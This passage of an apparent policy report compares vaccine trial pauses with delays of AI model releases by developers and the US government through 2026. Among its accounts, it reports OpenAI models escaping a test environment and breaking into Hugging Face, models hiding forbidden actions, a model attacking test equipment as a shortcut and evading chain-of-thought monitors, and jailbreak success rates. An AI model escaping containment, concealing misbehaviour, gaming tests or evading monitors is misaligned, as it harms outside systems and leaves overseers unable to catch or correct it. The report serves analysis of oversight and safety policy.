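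Neither pause had anything to do with the pledge. Companies stop trials over unexplained illnesses in normal years too, and the boards and regulators who can require it already existed. The race did little to change this, which was unusual. The Johnson & Johnson case also shows that a pause can fail to identify a side effect. The volunteer had a blood clot in the brain and a shortage of platelets, the cells that help blood to clot. In April 2021, after the vaccine had gone on sale, American regulators halted its use for ten days because several women had developed the same rare combination. During the trial, one case among tens of thousands of volunteers had not been enough for anyone to recognise it as a side effect.

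The FDA then set a condition that the pledge had left open. In September it told the companies that they could apply for emergency authorisation only after at least half of the volunteers in a trial had been followed for two months after their last dose. Serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within about six weeks, as most of the nerve disorders had in 1976. The White House held up publication of the rule for about two weeks, until October. Trump called the rule a political hit job, because it made authorisation before the election practically impossible.

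The vaccines' delay came fairly clearly from the FDA's rule rather than the pledge. On 16 October Pfizer's chief executive, Albert Bourla, wrote that the company would reach the two-month mark in the third week of November and expected to have its manufacturing data ready before then. On 9 November Pfizer announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. From that day the pledge, read literally, gave the company little reason to wait, but it applied for authorization only on 20 November, when it had the two months of data the FDA required.

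The pledge probably mattered earlier and less directly. Between 30 August and the FDA's new condition, the agency's head had suggested that it might accept an early application. Under the pledge, any of the nine companies that applied without any Phase 3 results, as Russia's developers had in effect done at home, would have openly broken its word. The pledge also committed the companies to the FDA's requirements before the agency tightened them. When the White House objected to the two-month condition, no leading manufacturer was willing to say publicly that the condition was unnecessary.

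The companies also had much less to lose by waiting than the companies in the table. The American government had already ordered 100 million doses from Pfizer for $1.95 billion, payable once the vaccine was authorised, and had signed similar deals with other developers. Every working vaccine would sell out for months, so the second company to launch would lose few customers to the first. Moderna's vaccine was authorised on 18 December, a week after Pfizer's, and the company still sold more than $17 billion worth in 2021. A company that applied alone on thin evidence would have faced a very suspicious public. This is close to the second case above, where assurance is enough, and the pledge was an easy way to provide it. Fear of lawsuits can't explain much of the restraint, because the law already protected makers of emergency vaccines from most claims.

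The rule led to deaths by delaying vaccination. Measured from Pfizer's first results, it delayed the application by 11 days. The delay may have been longer, because Pfizer had originally planned to look at its data after only 32 infections but dropped that early look after talks with the FDA. With the early look and without the rule, Pfizer might have applied in late October, nearly four weeks sooner. In December, more than 5,000 residents of American nursing homes were dying of Covid-19 each week. If starting vaccinations a week earlier had prevented half of one week's deaths, each week of delay led to about 2,500 deaths in nursing homes alone. That makes roughly 4,000 deaths for the 11 days, and perhaps up to 10,000 for four weeks. These estimates are very rough, and the higher one is probably too high, since Pfizer had fewer doses in November and deaths were lower then.

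The two months of data reassured people about common side effects, but the trial was too small to reveal very rare ones. The rule's larger benefit may have been trust. The Pew Research Center found that 51% of Americans would probably or definitely take a vaccine in September 2020, and 60% in late November. Much of that rise surely came from the excellent trial results. But one percentage point of American adults is about 2.5 million people, so persuading a small share of adults would have been enough to make up for a delay of a week or two. An early authorisation that went wrong could have put many more people off vaccination, even with vaccines from companies that had waited.

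## AI models held back by their own developers

In 2020 the vaccine makers waited because the FDA set a condition. The delay cost them little because governments had already ordered their doses. No agency in the United States had to approve an AI model before its developer sold it, and no government paid developers to wait. The companies below decided for themselves to hold a model back. As in the first section, the tests are whether the model was otherwise ready, whether safety was the real reason for the delay, and whether the company would have released the model sooner without the safety concern.

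### Five early cases

In February 2019 OpenAI, then a non-profit research laboratory, announced GPT-2, a model that continued any text a user typed. It published only a version about a twelfth the size of the full model, because it feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news and spam. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the full model in November. OpenAI had published its previous model in full, so without this fear it would almost certainly have done the same with GPT-2. In August two graduates of Brown University put online a copy about the size of the full model, so the last months of waiting can't have achieved much. OpenAI reported in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. It wasn't selling GPT-2, so the delay did it little harm beyond mockery from researchers who accused it of exaggerating the danger for publicity.

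Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 and a better one, LaMDA, in May 2021, but kept both from the public. The Wall Street Journal later reported that two engineers behind the work had pressed for release, and that executives refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's standards on safety and fairness. Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Its chatbots confidently stated falsehoods, which would embarrass a search company, and a single written answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links.

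OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, with an advertisement that contained a false claim about a space telescope. Its parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Bard opened to the public on 21 March, and Bloomberg reported that a manager had overruled staff reviewers who thought it was not ready. Bard still made things up, a flaw that had helped keep Google's chatbots private for three years, but competition from ChatGPT had made it riskier for Google to wait.

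Anthropic trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of selling it. A year later, it explained that it had not wanted to speed up progress in AI, and that it was now selling Claude because the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It had worried more that a launch might start a race than that Claude might harm customers. Only Anthropic's own account supports this motive, but ChatGPT's success suggests that many people would have used Claude in 2022, so Anthropic gave up a real chance to be first.

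OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, the same day Anthropic released Claude. In the meantime, OpenAI tested the model with more than 50 outside experts and trained it further. It reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor to answer forbidden requests. The same training made GPT-4 better at following ordinary instructions, so OpenAI would have needed some of those months anyway. Microsoft had already put a version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February, where it threatened some users.

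In July 2025 OpenAI planned to publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. A few days before the launch, its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed it for more safety tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025). OpenAI's Aidan Clark pointed out that "this one can't be deprecated". Unlike a car maker, a developer can't recall its product once thousands of strangers have copied it. OpenAI released the model, called gpt-oss, on 5 August, about three weeks late. It also published an experiment in which its researchers trained the model to help with biological and computer attacks, and the result still fell short of the company's own danger level. The experiment is fairly good evidence that the safety tests were real. OpenAI had also postponed the model in June, for ordinary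 research reasons.

| Model | Was it otherwise ready? | Was safety the real reason? | Would it have come out sooner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Yes, though not for sale | Mostly | Yes, by up to nine months |
| Google's chatbots | Doubtful | Partly | Perhaps, but Google also had advertising to protect |
| Claude, 2022 | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Yes, by Anthropic's account | Probably, by more than six months |
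| GPT-4 | Not entirely | Partly | Probably, by less than seven months |
| gpt-oss | Yes | Probably | Yes, by about three weeks |

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a report on a model's abilities and safety tests, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not intend to sell to the public. Its researchers had asked the model to look for unknown flaws in widely used software and to write exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that it could do both for every major operating system and every major web browser. One flaw, in an operating system known for its security, was 27 years old. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while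 Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it for an exploit in the evening and had one by morning.

Anthropic had not trained the model to do this. The ability came with general improvements in programming and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing software. Microsoft could fix Recall by encrypting a database, but Anthropic could not remove the skill that made Mythos Preview dangerous without damaging the skills that customers would pay for.

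More than 99% of the flaws Anthropic had found were still unpatched in April. If it had released the model to everyone, attackers could have found many of the same flaws before anyone fixed them. In the waiting condition, each patch lowers p1, the chance of serious harm if the company ships later. The delay therefore had a clear purpose, and progress was easy to measure by counting patches.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also covered how the model behaved when no one was trying to misuse it. Anthropic rated Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, meaning the one that behaved most nearly as its makers intended. But it reported rare cases in which its models had taken clearly forbidden actions and, even more rarely, seemed to hide them. Because early versions looked so capable, Anthropic for the first time held a 24-hour review before letting staff use a model widely, and wide use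 began on 24 February. It judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Anthropic first gave outside access to Mythos Preview to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The launch partners included Apple, Amazon Web Services, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft and Google, which sells competing models. The partners could use the model only to find and fix security flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, which shares the programme's name, the company offered up to $100 million in free use and charged $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens.

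Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and announced about 150 new members in more than 15 countries. It said that selling such a model to everyone would require safeguards that stop misuse without blocking legitimate work, and that, as far as Anthropic knew, no AI developer had yet built them.

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale. When a user asks about certain topics in computer security, biology or chemistry, the system passes the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Only approved partners got Mythos 5, which uses the same new underlying model without some of these restrictions. Later that month the US government made Anthropic suspend both models.

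The statement of 2 June is hard to reconcile with the launch of 9 June. Part of the explanation may be that Anthropic accepted less precise safeguards. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, told Axios that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and would block some legitimate work at first. Rerouting every suspicious request is much easier than telling a defender from an attacker. Anthropic also had a commercial motive. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, noted that the company had confidentially filed papers for a stock market listing just over a week before the launch. Penn told Nolan that confidence in the safeguards determined the timing. Anthropic reported that, in early data, at least 95% of sessions ran without any rerouting, which shows that the blocks rarely affected customers but doesn't measure how often they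 stopped an attacker.

The delay before Fable 5's release was nine weeks counted from the system card, or 15 weeks counted from the first version that staff could use. The longer figure is probably close to what Amodei meant when he spoke of four months. Mythos Preview itself never went on general sale, since Fable 5 was a new model with new safeguards. Nine weeks is much shorter than the illustrative 24-week head start in Landolt and colleagues' model.

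Mythos Preview was clearly good enough to sell, since organisations were using it to find thousands of flaws. Ordinary customers might not have bought much of it, because it cost five times as much as Opus 4.8. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, thought the caution was justified, though he observed that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to build buzz. He cited maintainers of major open-source software who had recently begun to receive many accurate AI-written reports of flaws. They did not work for Anthropic and had no reason to advertise its model.

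Neither outside rules nor Anthropic's own required the delay. According to a footnote in the system card, the decision did not follow from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework Anthropic has used since 2023. Under that policy, the card examined chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low. It covered computer security in a separate chapter. The policy alone would have allowed Anthropic to sell Mythos Preview in April.

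The choice was therefore entirely Anthropic's, which worried some critics. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper as saying that a private company now held powerful exploits for almost every well-known piece of software. Withholding a model protects the public only while the company can keep it secure, and Platformer added that thieves had a much stronger reason to steal this one.

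### Astra, from July to September 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI did not catch the intrusion when it happened, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The models were not on sale in the form that did the damage, whereas most of the products in this report were harmless while they were held back from sale. The nearest comparison is thalidomide in the United States, where Merrell's samples injured children while Frances Kelsey was still keeping the drug off the market.

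OpenAI responded by restricting what models could do inside its research systems. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model tries tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. On 5 August one of OpenAI's engineers told a security conference that the company was deliberately slowing its research.

The next evening OpenAI reached a conclusion about an unreleased model, Astra, which had played no part in the July incident. Its safety framework, first published in 2023, sets a "Critical" level for computer security. A model reaches it in either of two ways:

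- It can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, critical real-world systems and build working exploits for them without human help.
- It can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability. It paused all internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments, limited network access and stronger protection for the model's files. Like NASA with Starliner's thrusters, OpenAI treated uncertainty as a reason to stop. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*).

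OpenAI disclosed the two-week training pause on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it ran smaller ones to check how the models behaved. Many other research jobs were also on hold until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

Under the new rules, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alarm is false, they are expected to pause the work. Here too, the default is to stop, even without proof that the model is misbehaving.

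OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, its first model with that rating. During the tests, Astra had used two previously unknown flaws in one exploit. It had also broken out of a well-protected browser and run commands on the host computer. OpenAI still judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough to release Astra, with the most advanced security functions limited to a small group of testers.

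OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after it first announced its doubts. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT subscribers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

Safety may have delayed Astra by more or less than 27 days. OpenAI had not announced a release date before 7 August, and if Astra needed some of August for ordinary finishing work, the safety delay was shorter. But the earlier two-week pause had covered some of Astra's training. If that pause pushed everything back and the model was otherwise nearly ready, the delay could have been closer to six weeks. Neither figure includes the hold on the largest run, because that run was for later versions of Astra.

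The dates also help to separate the causes. The Hugging Face break-in probably caused the pause in training, and the framework caused the extra controls on Astra and the additional tests before release. OpenAI's engineers were already slowing down before the company reached its conclusion about Astra, and on 1 September OpenAI said the two-week pause came after the Hugging Face incident. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI described its new safeguards as "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But without the break-in, OpenAI might have had far fewer controls ready to apply to Astra.

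### What the delay cost and what improved

OpenAI did not publish a total cost, though it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the July incident alone had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million.

The new monitoring will be a greater burden than the pause in the long run, because it continues after the pause ends. OpenAI estimated that it takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored model uses. OpenAI extended similar monitoring to customers whenever Astra uses outside tools, which it said takes significant computing power. The monitors can also stop customers' legitimate work by mistake. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* noted that the limits would also prevent some legitimate security work by agencies and businesses.

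OpenAI's main figure for the benefit is that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in the company's tests of computer attacks, compared with 59% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The tests used jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into breaking its rules. The share of jailbreaks that worked fell by about four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

The comparison slightly overstates Astra's advantage over Sol. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that it had designed its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to beat earlier models, so Sol was bound to do badly. To check that Astra had not just learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts in each test from an attacking program that it had not used in training.

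An 8.5% failure rate is also more serious when an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Attempts aren't independent, since a model that resists one version of a trick will often resist the next. But repeated attempts still add risk, so OpenAI also needs filters outside the model and checks on suspicious accounts.

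In another test based on the July incident, OpenAI gave models extremely hard security puzzles and left them the tempting shortcut of attacking the test's own equipment. Sol did so in about 55% of attempts and Astra in none. A few days after the launch, OpenAI added a warning that Astra's zero in one test does not establish that it would respect every limit elsewhere.

The August delay can't explain all of these improvements. OpenAI attributed Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the data it used at the start of training, and a company can't redo that in a few weeks. The delay mainly gave OpenAI time to secure its systems, extend the monitoring and test what it had already trained. This made it more like Microsoft's final security review than the 2002 halt, when Windows engineers stopped writing new code.

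Much of OpenAI's monitoring relies on the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Astra was better than Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra sometimes evaded the monitors when OpenAI's testers told it to. OpenAI found that Astra misbehaved less often than Sol without such instructions, and it saw no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. Still, it released a more dangerous model while one of its main tools for catching misbehaviour was becoming less reliable. It called this a serious trend and continued to study it after the launch.

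### Critics and rivals

OpenAI began its pause only after its models had broken into another company. It then admitted that it had closely monitored only the work it considered riskiest. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune that watching the logs of such systems was "101 of agent monitoring". The framework calls for safeguards during development, but OpenAI learned that Astra might be Critical just four weeks before releasing it. A company can test an ability only once a model has it, so such a rule will tend to take effect late unless the safeguards are in place before training reaches the danger level.

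The pause was also partial. OpenAI kept working on products for customers and continued smaller training runs. It restarted its largest run four days before it confirmed Astra's rating. Anthropic had published a 186-page report on 14 August and argued that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* said of the two companies that "neither is stopping". A partial pause can still be sensible. If the danger comes from models that can run code and reach the internet, stopping that work first is better than stopping everything, and the smaller runs let OpenAI check whether its new controls worked.

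The criticism of the framework is harder to answer. On the day it described the pause, OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework that had required the extra controls. It wanted to combine the safeguards for training and release and better reflect what future models could do. Axios noted that most of the old framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. The new version could be stricter, but OpenAI wrote the Critical level, ran the tests, and decided two weeks later that the safeguards were sufficient. Car makers also certify their own products, but against federal standards that they can't rewrite. In February, Anthropic had dropped its own promise to pause training if its models outran its ability to control them.

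Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, defended the pause, arguing that companies should have enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, however long that takes. On that view, the 27-day pause should be judged by whether the tests could have kept Astra back for longer, not by its length. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, thought OpenAI was making a genuine effort and would have lost more researchers without the pause. He told Axios that the length and strength of such efforts would depend on market pressure and on how hard companies find it to check their own models.

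OpenAI faced considerable pressure from its rivals. Anthropic was selling a new model, Claude Opus 5, by early August, and Anthropic, Google and Meta all announced updates to their leading models in the week of Astra's launch. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) listed Claude Fable 5.1 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the rivals OpenAI compared Astra with. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) judged that OpenAI had fallen behind its rivals' pace of releases, and Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) described a company trying to regain the initiative.

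Even so, the delay does not seem to have hurt OpenAI's position much. It kept selling Sol while customers waited, much as Microsoft kept selling Windows 2000. Astra then beat Fable 5.1 on most of the comparisons that OpenAI published. OpenAI charged the same for Astra as Anthropic did for Fable 5 and 5.1 (Willison, 2026, *GPT‑6 Astra*), so it evidently saw no need to offer a discount for arriving late. A developer whose model is likely to lead the market can accept a delay of a few weeks more easily than one that is about to fall behind.

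## AI models held back by governments

The US government intervened in the sale of three AI models in June 2026, two months before OpenAI decided for itself when Astra was safe enough to sell. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export rules to stop Anthropic selling two models, one of which had been on general sale for three days. On 26 June OpenAI limited a new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved customers at the White House's request. At the time, officials were still writing the procedure that President Trump had ordered for such cases.

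### The order of 2 June

Trump signed the order after weeks of infighting over how strict and binding the new programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave officials 60 days to devise classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the National Security Agency, an intelligence service that also protects military networks, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

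Officials also had to design a framework for reviewing these models. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. In the order, the 30 days come before the release to those partners, though several news reports took them to be the time before public release. A developer that used all 30 days and then spent a month with partners would delay public release by about two months.

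Taking part is voluntary. A separate clause bars officials from reading the section on new models as authorising a mandatory licence, "preclearance" or permit. The order leaves intact departments' existing powers under other laws, and it gives nobody a right to sue if officials ignore it. Ten days later, Commerce used one of those existing powers.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Their prompts got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable 5 off the market voluntarily. When the FDA wanted Sarepta to stop shipping its gene therapy, it also began by asking the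 company to do so voluntarily.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring it to get a licence before any foreign national could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the less restricted version for approved partners. The rule applied even to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It had no reliable way to check customers' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

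The Commerce Department had sent an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce's head of export controls told S&P Global that such letters don't need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. He said the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, not on a phone call.

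The Commerce Department cited two powers. A 2018 statute allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the export regulations let officials require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreigner. It noted that Commerce had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet was not an export. A bill to give the department power over remote access was pending in Congress, which suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power.

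Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the legal problem. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. But someone using Fable 5 sees only its answers, not its code or its weights, the numbers set during training. In 2016 Commerce explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. The rules also exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it with effort.

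Commerce's best reply is that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay describes the legal backing as novel and uncertain, while Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the claim of legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the directive. Commerce withdrew the directive a week later.

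Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models on sale could find the same flaws. All eight models Anthropic tried could write the same demonstration, including its small, cheap model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Spencer Fane also mentions an open letter in which more than 80 cybersecurity executives called the threat overstated, and Commerce's own AI testing centre agreed that Fable 5's old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If attackers could get the same help elsewhere, switching Fable 5 off hardly changed the chance of harm, so p1 in the waiting condition was nearly as high as p0.

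Officials had less information on 12 June. The model beneath Fable 5's safeguards could find and exploit flaws better than nearly any human, and a small gap in those safeguards might have led to a larger one. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Commerce, by contrast, stopped sales before anyone had reported any harm. It had a fair reason to do so for a few days while experts examined the method. An 18-day halt is harder to justify, because the company could test the method against other models in much less time.

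On 26 June the Commerce Department exempted Mythos 5 from the controls for Anthropic's foreign employees and for a group of American companies and agencies, which numbered more than 100 according to Bove. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon method in more than 99% of cases but also blocked more harmless programming requests.

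Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models, to report serious misuse quickly, and to contribute staff and computing power to joint research. In return, Commerce lifted the licence requirement, but the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, reserved the right to impose it again if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane pointed out that Lutnick's letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

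### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science policy, asked it to limit the launch. Axios called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source said officials had intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities. Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model, so he spoke to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June.

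The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was limiting access at the government's request and didn't want such a process to become "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from people who defend computer systems, among others. The model went on general sale on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

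No law required OpenAI to wait, and the government cited none. OpenAI's own safety framework didn't require a delay either, because the strongest version, Sol, had failed to produce a complete working attack on the browsers OpenAI tested. But OpenAI admitted that its tests couldn't capture every way people might use the model, and cited that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reported that human testers would spend two more weeks trying to break the safeguards. Some of the 13 days therefore went to useful work, and OpenAI might have taken a few of them anyway.

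The delay also hurt OpenAI less than it would have a month earlier, because Anthropic's best models had been off the market for two weeks when the preview began. Fable 5 came back only eight days before GPT-5.6 went on general sale.

### The framework that nobody published

Officials finished the review framework by the deadline at the start of August. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with those three companies and others, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies at the meeting agreed to the framework.

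The order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. Even so, the White House planned to share the framework's details only with participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). That leaves allied governments unsure whether they count as trusted partners. In *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. In September, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that a coalition of groups from left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework. It still hadn't done so by 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers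 from sharing them with other governments.

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the framework exempts open-weight models, citing three people familiar with it.

### Licensing in all but name

Conner's headline calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, and many others have made the same charge. Roytburg and Nolan quote Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, saying that the United States has had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter to Lutnick published by Rep. Liccardo's office, described the June directive as a licence requirement for publicly distributing a model.

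Spencer Fane makes the fullest argument that a developer will treat a White House request as an order, because Commerce can take a model off the market within hours and a company that disobeys risks criminal penalties. The timing supports this. Two weeks after Commerce shut down its closest rival, OpenAI agreed to let the government approve each customer.

The threat of a shutdown can work even if the government probably wouldn't carry it out. Suppose Altman thought that refusing to wait risked an 18-day shutdown like Anthropic's, and that every lost day cost the same. Waiting 13 days would have cost less on average if the chance of a shutdown was above 13/18, or about 72%. But a shutdown also disrupts customers who have already built the model into their work. If that makes each day of it twice as costly as a day of delay, the threshold falls to 36%. In late June nobody knew when Fable 5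 would return, so Altman could reasonably have feared a shutdown longer than 18 days, which would lower the threshold further.

The White House denies that it licenses AI releases. After Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted its restrictions on GPT-5.6, an official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the companies alone decide when to release, citing the order's clause on licensing. OpenAI also called its own case voluntary, unlike Anthropic's.

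Some evidence supports this view. OpenAI was working with officials on the release before the Commerce directive, so the directive can't explain all of its cooperation. It may better explain why the company accepted stricter limits than it had expected. A licence also normally comes with a standard that an applicant can meet, and the government had none in June. Google or Meta could have launched a model that week without asking anybody.

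The clause on licensing is weak evidence, though. Nothing in the section authorises a licensing requirement, but a different law still could, and Commerce did impose a licence requirement on Anthropic. The lack of a standard also makes matters worse for developers, who can't prepare for a test they don't know and must keep officials happy instead. This matters particularly for Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over its refusal to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. No evidence shows that this dispute caused the June directive, but if it did, Anthropic could not have proved it without published criteria.

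"Licensing" accurately describes Fable 5's situation for 18 days. For GPT-5.6, it describes how the request probably felt to OpenAI better than it describes the law. Since August, the most capable closed models have faced something close to approval before sale, because most large developers have agreed to join a review and Commerce has already used the power behind it once. A developer could still test this by refusing, and a court might find that Commerce had exceeded its powers.

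Few people defend the arrangement as permanent. Anthropic wrote on the day of the shutdown that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute. Out of Control's *What's Worse Than an “FDA for AI”?* said the episode would probably help Anthropic get the pre-release licensing it has called for. The piece opposed such licensing but also urged Congress to set clear standards. War on the Rocks argued that the voluntary approach had failed and that the country needed the kind of standing body the order avoids creating.

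### State laws

American states can't stop a release the way Commerce did. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. They must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

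SB 53 can still delay a release indirectly, because a large developer must follow the framework it has published. If it has promised not to sell a model above some danger level without certain safeguards, selling the model without them is a violation. But a developer may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is also very small compared with the revenue from a leading model, as GM's $35 million fine was compared with its sales. A stricter Californian bill, SB 1047, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

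New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Legislators passed a version in 2025 with a similar ban on releasing dangerous models, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban. The state has already opened registration, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them $1 million.

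Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An annual audit will usually come after a release, but it may reveal that a developer skipped a promised test, which outsiders can't easily discover under the other two laws.

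### Brussels and Beijing

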